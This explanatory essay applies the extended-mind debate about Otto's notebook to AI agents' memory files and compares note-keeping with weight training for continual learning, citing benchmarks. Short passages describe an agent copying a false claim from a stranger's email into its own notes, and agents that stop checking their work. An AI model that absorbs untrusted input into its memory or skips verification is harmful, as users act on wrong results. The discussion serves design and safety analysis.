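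## Can a notebook be part of a memory?

When a harness loads the same file into every session, the agent never works without it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that when a person depends this heavily on a notebook, the notebook is part of his mind. If the argument applied to agents, the office agent would believe that the supplier was at 40 Dock Street even before it read the note.

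### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, just as people believe most of what they know without having it in mind. Philosophers call this a standing belief.

Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto, too, believed the museum was there before he looked. In their view, information counts as a belief because of how it guides a person's actions, and it can do that from outside the skull.

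Clark and Chalmers think Otto had a belief about the address before he looked it up in his notebook. One might object that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, and learned the address when he read it. But we could also say that Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and then consulted her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing about her walk. Clark and Chalmers think it explains nothing about Otto's walk either, since he uses the notebook as routinely as she uses her memory.

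They also imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The two men are physically identical from the skin inward, but they walk to different streets. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the twin believes the museum is on 51st Street, and that the difference between the two beliefs lies in the notebooks.

The example relies on a rule that Clark later named the parity principle. If a process outside the body contributes to a task, and we would readily call it part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of that person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain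 implant did the same job, we would probably count it as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button.

### The conditions, applied to a memory file

Clark and Chalmers don't claim that everything a person could look up is part of his mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case:

- **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
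- **Easy access:** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** He accepts what he finds as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement:** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because a person might acquire a belief without being aware of it. Clark's later reply to critics, *Memento's Revenge*, lists only the other three conditions. He thinks a book on a shelf at home doesn't meet them. Neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically accept what a search turns up.

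An agent's file meets the condition of constant use if the harness loads it in full, as Hermes does with its two short files. A file that the model has to choose to open meets the condition less clearly. Clark and Chalmers say that if someone often acts without consulting a personal organiser, its contents count less clearly among their beliefs. An agent that tidies an inbox without opening the file that contains the deletion rule is in much the same position.

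To examine the condition of easy access, Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose brain has a poor connection to its own memory. They would still say she believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle and only sometimes succeeded. A retrieval store can be unreliable in the same way. It may return a user's pollen allergy when someone asks about allergies, but miss it when the agent is planning a picnic. Clark and Chalmers accept that some intermediate cases have no definite answer, and this may be one of them.

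Agents differ most from Otto in that he consciously endorsed his notebook's entries when he wrote them. A user writes a CLAUDE.md file, so the agent hasn't endorsed its contents before first loading them. In a fact store, a separate model may decide what to record. Claude's automatic notes are closer to Otto's entries, because Claude judged them worth saving in an earlier session. But two of Claude's sessions may share only their weights and some files, whereas Otto is the same man from one day to the next. It is also unclear whether a language model consciously endorses anything, though we could drop "consciously" and ask only whether the agent judged the entry to be true.

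Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that the past-endorsement criterion creates a problem for Clark and Chalmers whether they keep it or drop it. If they drop it, their view implies that Otto believes every listed phone number, because he can easily call directory assistance and he accepts whatever the operator tells him. If they keep it, what counts as his belief depends on an event inside his head, which makes the notebook look more like a tool that his mind uses. Without the criterion, an agent that trusts a large website would likewise believe everything on it, including pages it had never opened.

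### Trusting a note and checking it

Automatic endorsement matters most for reliability. Inga doesn't weigh the evidence for 53rd Street before she sets off. An agent that posts a contract to 40 Dock Street without asking who wrote the address or when treats its note the same way, and to that extent the note works like a belief.

But automatic endorsement also lets false and outdated entries through. Otto's twin, whose notebook lists the wrong street, trusts it as readily as Otto trusts his. If the museum had moved last month, Otto and Inga would both go to the old address. This doesn't count against Clark and Chalmers, because beliefs can be false. But an agent's note could qualify as a belief and still lead the agent to send the contract to an empty building.

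Clark accepts that the notebook's status depends on Otto's trust. If someone began to tamper with it, and Otto noticed and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Clark contrasts its entries with other people's opinions, which we usually examine before accepting.

Suppose the office agent phones the supplier before posting the contract. We can explain the call only by saying that the agent had read "40 Dock Street" in its file and thought the file might be wrong. Clark and Chalmers rejected this two-step description for Otto, but here the extra step is necessary. Until the supplier answers, the agent has only a report of the address, as it would if a colleague had mentioned it. It has to judge the report the same way, by asking how the writer knew, how long ago that was and whether anyone had a reason to mislead. If it does this with every entry, its file works like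 testimony from someone else.

Several remedies that helped agents in experiments also make their notes more like testimony. These include labelling each note with its source and date, wording it to express doubt, and looking for outside evidence before an action with serious consequences. They make the agent's file less like Otto's notebook, but they also make the agent safer, which is worthwhile for anyone who mainly wants the contract to arrive.

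People don't accept everything they seem to remember, either. In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) uses research on forgetting and metamemory (people's monitoring of their own memory) to argue that biological memory itself fails most of the four conditions. Someone may remember an address, feel unsure of it and look it up. An agent that trusts its file when posting leaflets but checks it when posting contracts treats the file much as a careful person treats her own memory.

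### Is the notebook a part or only a cause?

Many philosophers reject the argument even for Otto. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke that asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and has Clark answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse him of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it.

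The same distinction applies to experiments in which researchers change an agent's notes. The agent on the simulated island built taller towers after researchers erased a false belief from its files. Clark and Chalmers say that removing an external component can lower a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would, and they treat this as a sign that the person and the component form one system. On Adams and Aizawa's view, such a result would show only that the notes affect what the agent does. Both sides can agree on the size of the effect, which is what someone deciding whether to keep the notes needs to know.

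Adams and Aizawa say that a theory of the mind's boundaries has to specify what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve "non-derived" content. Written words get their meaning from convention, but in their view thoughts do not. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what is cognitive.

Clark replies by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. The words would have their meaning by convention, but we would surely count the store as part of the Martians' minds. So a mind can include some items whose meaning comes from convention, provided that they connect in the right way with the rest. Clark agrees that a notebook by itself would not be a mind, but points out that a single neuron wouldn't be one either. Adams and Aizawa answer that they only ever required a cognitive process to involve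 some non-derived content, not to have it in every part.

By their test, an agent's file could be part of a mind only if the model had some non-derived content. A sceptic could deny that it has any, and then there would be no mind for the file to belong to. The dispute about Otto doesn't raise this problem, because everyone agrees that he has a mind.

Zed Adams and Maher take a position between these two in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the argument commits the fallacy, but hold that a mind extends across a system only if the whole system takes responsibility for its "semantic activity" (roughly, for what it represents as true). An agent that recorded "renewal sent" might meet this standard if it corrected the record when the email bounced, but not if it left the record unchanged.

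Brie Gertler accepts that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his standing beliefs are, but she objects that including it threatens the ideas that people have special access to their own minds and that one person's mind is distinct from another's. One way to avoid this is to say that standing beliefs aren't part of the mind either, and that the mind includes only what someone is thinking now. Clark and Chalmers call this view extreme but concede that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto believes what is in his notebook. For an AI agent, the view would presumably exclude every note that isn't in the context window.

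### How notebooks and biological memory behave

Rupert compares notebooks with psychologists' findings about human memory. In one type of experiment, people learn the names of married couples. The experimenter then tells them that everyone has divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new couples. They learn these more slowly than the first set because the old pairs interfere, an effect called negative transfer. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook could just read the second.

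One study found that people also remember a pair of words, such as "cow" and "ball", better when they make up a sentence linking them than when the experimenter supplies one. A notebook entry is no easier to look up if its owner invented the sentence. Rupert concludes that memories and notebooks are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes. He prefers the view that thinking is "embedded", meaning that it depends heavily on tools and surroundings outside the mind. He argues that this view explains the same facts without redrawing the mind's boundaries.

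Clark replies that a notebook doesn't have to behave like a brain in every respect. His test is how the information guides a person who has retrieved it. A psychologist might trick a witness into misremembering the colour of a car, but the trick wouldn't work on a colour the witness had written down. In both cases, though, the witness would use the stored colour in the same way to answer questions and form further beliefs. Rupert argues that a category of memory broad enough to include both kinds of storage would explain little.

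Agents fit neither description exactly. A note in storage works like an entry in a notebook. But when an old note and its correction are both in the context window, the old note can interfere with the correction, as it did in tests of Qwen2.5-7B. This resembles negative transfer, except that software can stop the interference by removing the old note, while nobody can remove the old couples from a person's memory as cleanly.

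Michaelian raises a different objection. He finds that more realistic conditions would classify the usual examples of external memory in much the same way, but would still not capture what memory is for. He connects memory's function with imagination and thinking about the future, and concludes that external stores, however useful, are not memory because they do a job that biological memory doesn't do.

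For an agent, that difference can be an advantage. Clark accepts that human recall is partly reconstruction, influenced by a person's mood, goals and later experience. An agent that keeps rewriting its own lessons works more like human recall than one that keeps the original records, but it can perform much worse, as GPT-5.4 did on visual puzzles. Making a store more like human memory therefore won't necessarily improve it.

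### Other people can reach the notebook

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to counting a notebook as part of a memory because other people can get at it. *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* (Clark and Parsell, 2005) sets out his argument in order to answer it. He argues that the parts of a body evolved to cooperate, so signals between them need little checking. Information from outside may come from someone who gains by deceiving us, and people have developed ways to guard against this. Sterelny concludes that a real boundary separates a mind from its tools.

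Clark answers that people often don't stay on guard. Film viewers can miss a major change to a scene while their attention is elsewhere, and he attributes this to a sensible habit of relying on the world to stay as it is. He proposes to judge each case partly by how much a person checks the source. The less they check it, the more it works like part of their own memory.

Parsell sees a conflict between reliability and automatic endorsement. Otto needs to check his notebook to keep it reliable, but it counts as part of his mind only if he trusts it without checking. Parsell proposes putting some of the safeguards in the environment. Otto would recognise an entry in someone else's handwriting, a password can protect a phone, and backup copies protect against theft. With these safeguards, a person can reasonably trust a record without checking it.

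A harness can do something similar by recording who wrote each line of a memory file and rejecting edits from anyone without permission, so the model doesn't have to look for signs of tampering. But this doesn't stop the agent from copying a false claim from a stranger's email into its own notes. The entry would then be recorded as the agent's own, and a later session would have no reason to suspect it. A password also doesn't help when a true entry becomes false because the supplier has moved.

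Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had secretly added to his notebook, but they leave the question open. If believing an entry requires having endorsed it in the past, Otto wouldn't believe this one, even though he would still walk to whatever address it gave.

### Believing an address and intending to go

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right in all of these arguments, that would not show that a written intention governs action. Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he opens his notebook, and the notebook supplies only the address. Their theory is about belief, and they mention desire only in passing, when they suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of that customer's desires as well as his beliefs.

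The title of *Memento's Revenge* refers to a film whose hero, Leonard, can't form new memories and uses notes, photographs and tattoos to hunt for his wife's killer. Clark asks only whether the tattoos add to Leonard's knowledge and beliefs. He doesn't ask whether writing can carry an intention from one day to the next, though Leonard would be a natural example.

Suppose Otto's notebook also contains the entry "See the exhibition on Friday." When he looks up an address, he opens the notebook because he already wants to go somewhere. By Friday he may have forgotten about the exhibition, and he would then have no reason to look it up. He needs the entry to remind him, but he won't see it unless something else leads him to the right page.

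Even if he does see the entry, automatically endorsing it isn't enough. Endorsing it means believing that he planned to see the exhibition on Friday, and he can believe that and still stay at home. For the entry to work as an intention in Bratman's sense, it would have to lead him to try to go and to resist minor second thoughts, and none of the four conditions requires this.

We could add conditions for intentions, such as that the notebook's owner sees a plan when it falls due, normally starts to carry it out, and drops it only for a good reason. A notebook that met these conditions might deserve to count as part of the owner's will. Experiments can test whether an agent's file meets them, and the results so far are discouraging. On PM-Bench, agents completed no more due actions with a to-do list in view than without one.

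Of the office agent's three notes, then, only the supplier's address closely resembles Otto's entry. The agent looks it up because it already has something to post. The deletion rule and the renewal notice have to affect what the agent does when its current task gives it no reason to look them up.

### Cognitive artifacts

Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers in their review of agent design but don't commit to the stronger claims about what a mind is. The practical lesson they take from the debate is that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance.

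They rely more on Donald Norman's idea of a cognitive artifact, an external aid to thinking. Such an aid, like the shopping list, often changes the task instead of strengthening the person's ability. A map, for example, shows a traveller how places lie in relation to one another, so she can see what she would otherwise have to work out, but it doesn't improve her sense of direction.

Zhou and colleagues apply this to three parts of an agent's surroundings. Stored memory lets the agent recognise information instead of recalling it. Stored skills let it assemble a procedure from tested pieces instead of improvising one. Protocols, fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents, replace messages the model would otherwise make up each time. In each case, the model can stay the same while its task becomes easier.

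The model may still do the new task badly. If a store returns every address a supplier has ever had, the model has to pick the current address instead of remembering it, and some models often pick the wrong one. A developer therefore has to test the model on the task the artifact creates.

This argument does not depend on whether a map is part of the traveller's mind. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, similarly treats Otto's notebook as a scaffold, an outside support that helps him to know things. Someone who only wants a reliable agent can leave the question open too, because on either view the model should be tested with its file. If the file is part of the agent's mind, testing the model without it makes no sense, and if it is a tool that the model depends on, such a test will give misleading results.

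The answer could matter more for ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, so destroying Otto's notebook might be more like injuring him than damaging his property. Deleting an AI agent's memory file could wrong the agent only if the agent can be wronged at all, and the four conditions can't settle that.

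A developer can still use most of the conditions as a checklist, by asking whether the agent consults the file whenever it is relevant, whether it can retrieve the right entry, and who judged that entry to be true. The exception is automatic endorsement, because an agent should trust its file less than Otto trusts his notebook when a wrong entry could do serious harm.

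## Can notes take the place of learning?

A new employee at the office would write down the supplier's address, as the agent does. But after six months she would also write better letters and know which messages the owner wants to see immediately. AI researchers use the term "continual learning" for a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its release. They disagree about whether an agent can do this with text alone.

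### Patel's saxophone pupils

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that text is not enough to teach a skill. He writes that a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. He then imagines a teacher who allows each pupil one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says that no pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

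He repeated the argument in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In this version the pupils write the notes, and he claims that even an endless line of pupils could not write notes that would let the next one play well on her first try.

His evidence comes from his own work. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and improved once it had seen him rewrite one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. His human editors got better over months by noticing many small things. He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a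 person by 2032.

This is one user's experience with 2025 models. The analogy also assumes that the pupils have never played. A professional saxophonist can perform an unfamiliar tune from sheet music because she only needs the page to know which notes to play. An agent could therefore learn a lot from text if the model already has the skills the text requires.

### What can be written down

Any model that reads a fact in its notes, such as a supplier's address, can use it. A model can also follow written instructions for sending a renewal notice if it can already carry out each step.

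The owner's taste in letters is harder to put in a note. "Be brief and don't apologise" is easy to follow, but the owner might still dislike a letter that does both. Examples can convey more than a description. Patel's model improved after it read his rewritten paragraph, and he could have saved that paragraph for the next session. In his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommends giving the model a curated set of such examples at the start.

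A sense of what matters may be even harder to put into notes. Suppose forty emails arrive and two justify interrupting the owner. She may know which two without being able to state a rule, and an example covers only cases that resemble it. An agent that lacks this sense will also struggle to choose which examples to save. *Cortex* (2026), a method for moving what a model learns from its context into its weights, starts from experience that text can express. The paper allows that other experience may need to be learned differently.

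### The case for better notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that notes could do most of what people want from learning on the job. After finishing a task, an agent would write short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation it can open when needed. Agents already do this, but the author thinks models are still bad at it. To write a useful memory, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh session wouldn't, and how that session will react to the note.

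The author gives an example of how long the space would last. A model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The other half of the window fills up in

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the memories and compresses them. If the agent wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

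However, the agent might stop following its notes long before it ran out of room, since half a million tokens is far more than the 200 lines Anthropic advises for a CLAUDE.md file. The author expects most memories to point to the documentation, which would save space, but the agent would have to decide when to read it.

The essay also proposes training models to keep notes. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and a new session would use them on both similar and unrelated tasks. The training would reward notes that helped and penalise long ones. The author hadn't tested this. The training would change the weights, but only to teach note-keeping in general, so the developer could do it once for all users. Newer Claude models kept better notes while playing Pokémon, though they were better in other ways too.

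In the comments, one reader compares notes with the way people consolidate memories. The reader says an expert doesn't look up what she knows about her field, because experience has changed how she thinks. The author replies that a model can read thousands of times faster than a person and hold far more information at once, so reading notes may be closer to remembering for a model than for a person.

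Another commenter argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but can't learn to play like the best humans from the amount of material those humans learn from. The author replies that an agent could write down its mistakes and play better next time. Both could be right, since a player can improve a lot and remain far below a grandmaster. Much office work needs only competence, so the improvement the author describes may be enough for it.

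Mowshowitz questions the saxophone story. A developer can give a model hundreds of thousands of words of context, build tools for it, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary, none of which a music teacher can do with a pupil. He is confident that he could eventually write a program to make a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. That would get the music played, but it changes the task from instructing a pupil to programming a robot.

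Patel complained that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason as a comment in the code. He didn't know whether this worked yet, but the agent sees the comment whenever it is about to change that code.

### Do agents get better over a series of tasks?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving an agent a series of related problems in each of six fields, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing a strategic game. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the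 agent has learned becomes wrong.

To separate learning from ability, they also ran each agent with no memory of earlier problems. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% of the available improvement when it kept the full history in its context, the highest gain of any system. It achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad that it updated as it went. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents do improve with text alone, but these agents' own notes helped them less than the full history did. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents often held on to wrong conclusions from early in a series, even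 after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

A playbook helped more on some Gmail tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report that an ACE playbook raised a Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step tasks, the success rate was close to zero with or without the playbook.

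For a standing rule, consistent behavior matters more than an average improvement. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents with fixed weights, reviews a line of systems that learn by writing text and finds that none was tested for reliability over repeated trials.

### Text and training on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes directly. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers scored these attempts before letting it learn from them, so any benefit from learning had to come from earlier tasks.

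On the text route, the agent kept records of earlier attempts in its context. On the training route, the researchers updated a small set of added weights after each round of attempts, using two methods, reinforcement learning and self-distillation. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Self-distillation trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback.

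| What the agent carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights updated by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights updated by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of successful attempts | 49.4% |
| Records and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Text helped much more than training did. Combining them added another 2.2 points, which could be chance, but reinforcement learning raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points under all four ways of choosing which records to keep.

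The records saved the agent time because it stopped looking up things it already knew, but they also led it to stop checking its work. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running a single query. Reinforcement learning alone did as well as the records on those tasks. Adding reinforcement learning to the records restored much of the checking.

In one task, an agent had to split a $119 bill between four people. When it had only records, it asked each roommate for $31.25 in one attempt and finished without checking. When it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, it calculated the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with records alone and in all 16 with both.

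These results don't settle whether an agent's own notes can match training. The records were complete transcripts, which have usually worked better than notes an agent writes for itself. The training was also limited, and it might have helped more with a larger model or more tasks. Training has come out ahead in other comparisons. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one on following instructions under adversarial conditions, and *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites another in which an agent did better with its reflections trained into its weights than stored outside them.

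The training also depended on software that graded every attempt and on letting the model try each task 16 times. Offices lack both, and the office agent can send Friday's renewal notice only once. In a comment on Patel's first essay, Ryan Greenblatt likewise says that models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from. He thinks both weaknesses are matters of degree and are improving. He also suspects that ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, would have solved Patel's podcasting problems if someone had made it easy to use.

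### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on something new can damage what it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in small neural networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many abilities.

A model with a single weight, w, can show the problem. Suppose its error on an old task is (w − 2)² and its error on a new one is (w − 5)². Training on the old task sets w to 2, where the old task's error is 0. Training on the new task alone then moves w to 5, and the error on the old task rises to 9. Training on both equally would leave w at 3.5, with an error of 2.25 on each. A real model has billions of weights, so there may be settings that suit both tasks, but training on the new task alone does nothing to find them.

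The damage can be modest. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on several subjects in turn, and its average on three general tests it hadn't trained on fell from 50.4 to 46.2. With a gentler method, in which the model learned from a teacher's guidance on its own answers, the average was 51.3. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, describes two other remedies. Developers can mix old material into the new training, or freeze the original weights and train a small added set, called an adapter. Adapters work for small changes but not for large new skills.

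Written instructions can also lose earlier gains when they are updated. Harrington and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B tool use, finance questions and biology, one after another. One method, GEPA, rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. The only method that left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks was a form of self-distillation that pulled the model towards its own earlier answers.

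The results were quite different when the researchers used facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With self-distillation, that score fell from 0.30 to 0.15. If rewritten instructions lose something, a developer who kept the old file can restore it, or keep separate instructions for each job.

### What the laboratories have released

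In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from each user's everyday work. In August, Patel was still describing such models as something yet to come. Customers can already fine-tune some models, including Google's Gemini, but somebody has to set that up as a separate job.

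Google has published research on models built to learn after release. Its Titans design adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. In its Nested Learning design, some layers change quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". The test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google hadn't tested whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings.

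New companies are also working on the problem. Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Both sources are podcast pages from Sequoia, an investment firm, and neither gives test results.

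New models have arrived as often as *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumed. Last Week in AI (2026) lists five from Anthropic and OpenAI within a few weeks around September. A new model may write better letters from its first day, but it won't have the information that the supplier has moved unless that is in a note.

### Inspecting, correcting, deleting and moving

Notes have clear practical advantages over trained weights, at least when people can read them.

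| What the owner wants to do | With notes | With trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect what the agent learned | Read the file | Test how the agent behaves |
| Correct a mistake | Edit the line and any copies | Train again and check for damage |
| Delete one item | Remove the text and any copies | Retrain, or discard everything in the adapter |
| Move to a new model | Load the same file | Train the new model |

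*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that repeated fine-tuning lacks reliable ways to undo errors. A firm could keep old copies of the weights, but restoring one to remove a mistake would also remove everything the agent had learned since that copy was made.

Notes are also easier to keep private, because the office doesn't have to hand its correspondence to a developer for training. They can be cheaper too. Patel estimates that the large model DeepSeek V3 needs to serve more than 2,400 conversations at once to use its hardware efficiently. A person with a fully separate set of weights might pay a hundred times as much for the same work, though a small adapter would avoid most of the extra cost.

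Patel adds that a user whose model had learned for months would find it hard to switch providers, because it would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. A user can move a Markdown file to any provider, although the next model may interpret it differently.

Some text lacks these advantages, such as OpenAI's encrypted compaction items. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also warns that training a model to write short, useful memories could make its notes too dense for people to follow.

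### Would training make a commitment more reliable?

A rule stored in a model's weights would not depend on a search because, as *Cortex* points out, experience stored this way can influence the model's processing without first being identified as relevant. That would help with the rule against deleting email, which an agent may not retrieve when asked to tidy the inbox. The rule also couldn't be lost in a summary.

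But training makes a behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. In the bill-splitting task, adding reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the agent checked the final result from 6% to 44%. The agent still skipped the check in more than half of its attempts. These figures come from one task in one run, and training aimed at checking might do better.

A trained rule is also harder to verify. The owner can read the note "delete no email until the user confirms" and see that it includes the condition. If the rule were in the weights, she could check it only by testing the agent. If the agent passed 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of thumb of 3/n for n tests without a failure. She would need such tests for a written rule too, since a model may ignore it, but she would at least know what the agent had been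 told.

Commitments also have to end, and notes make this easier. When the user confirms the deletion, the office can edit one line of a file. Changing a trained rule would take more training, which could weaken the agent's other abilities. Training is even less suited to the renewal notice, because the agent has to act only once and so has nothing to practise.

Training makes more sense for habits that apply to every commitment, such as opening the memory file, looking for what is due and checking a result before reporting it. An agent could then keep using its notes, much like the patient who keeps opening his notebook after the trainer has left. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division, in which new experience goes first into the context, then into a long-term store, and only gradually into the weights,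 through infrequent updates.

Frequent weight updates would make an agent harder to trust with any commitment. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from training malicious tendencies into a model that learns from all of them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning. In a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan makes a similar point about methods that assume a fixed model. If the office agent passed a deletion test on Monday and its weights changed on Wednesday, the firm would have to test it again before Friday. If only its notes had changed, someone could compare the two versions of the file to see which lines were new.
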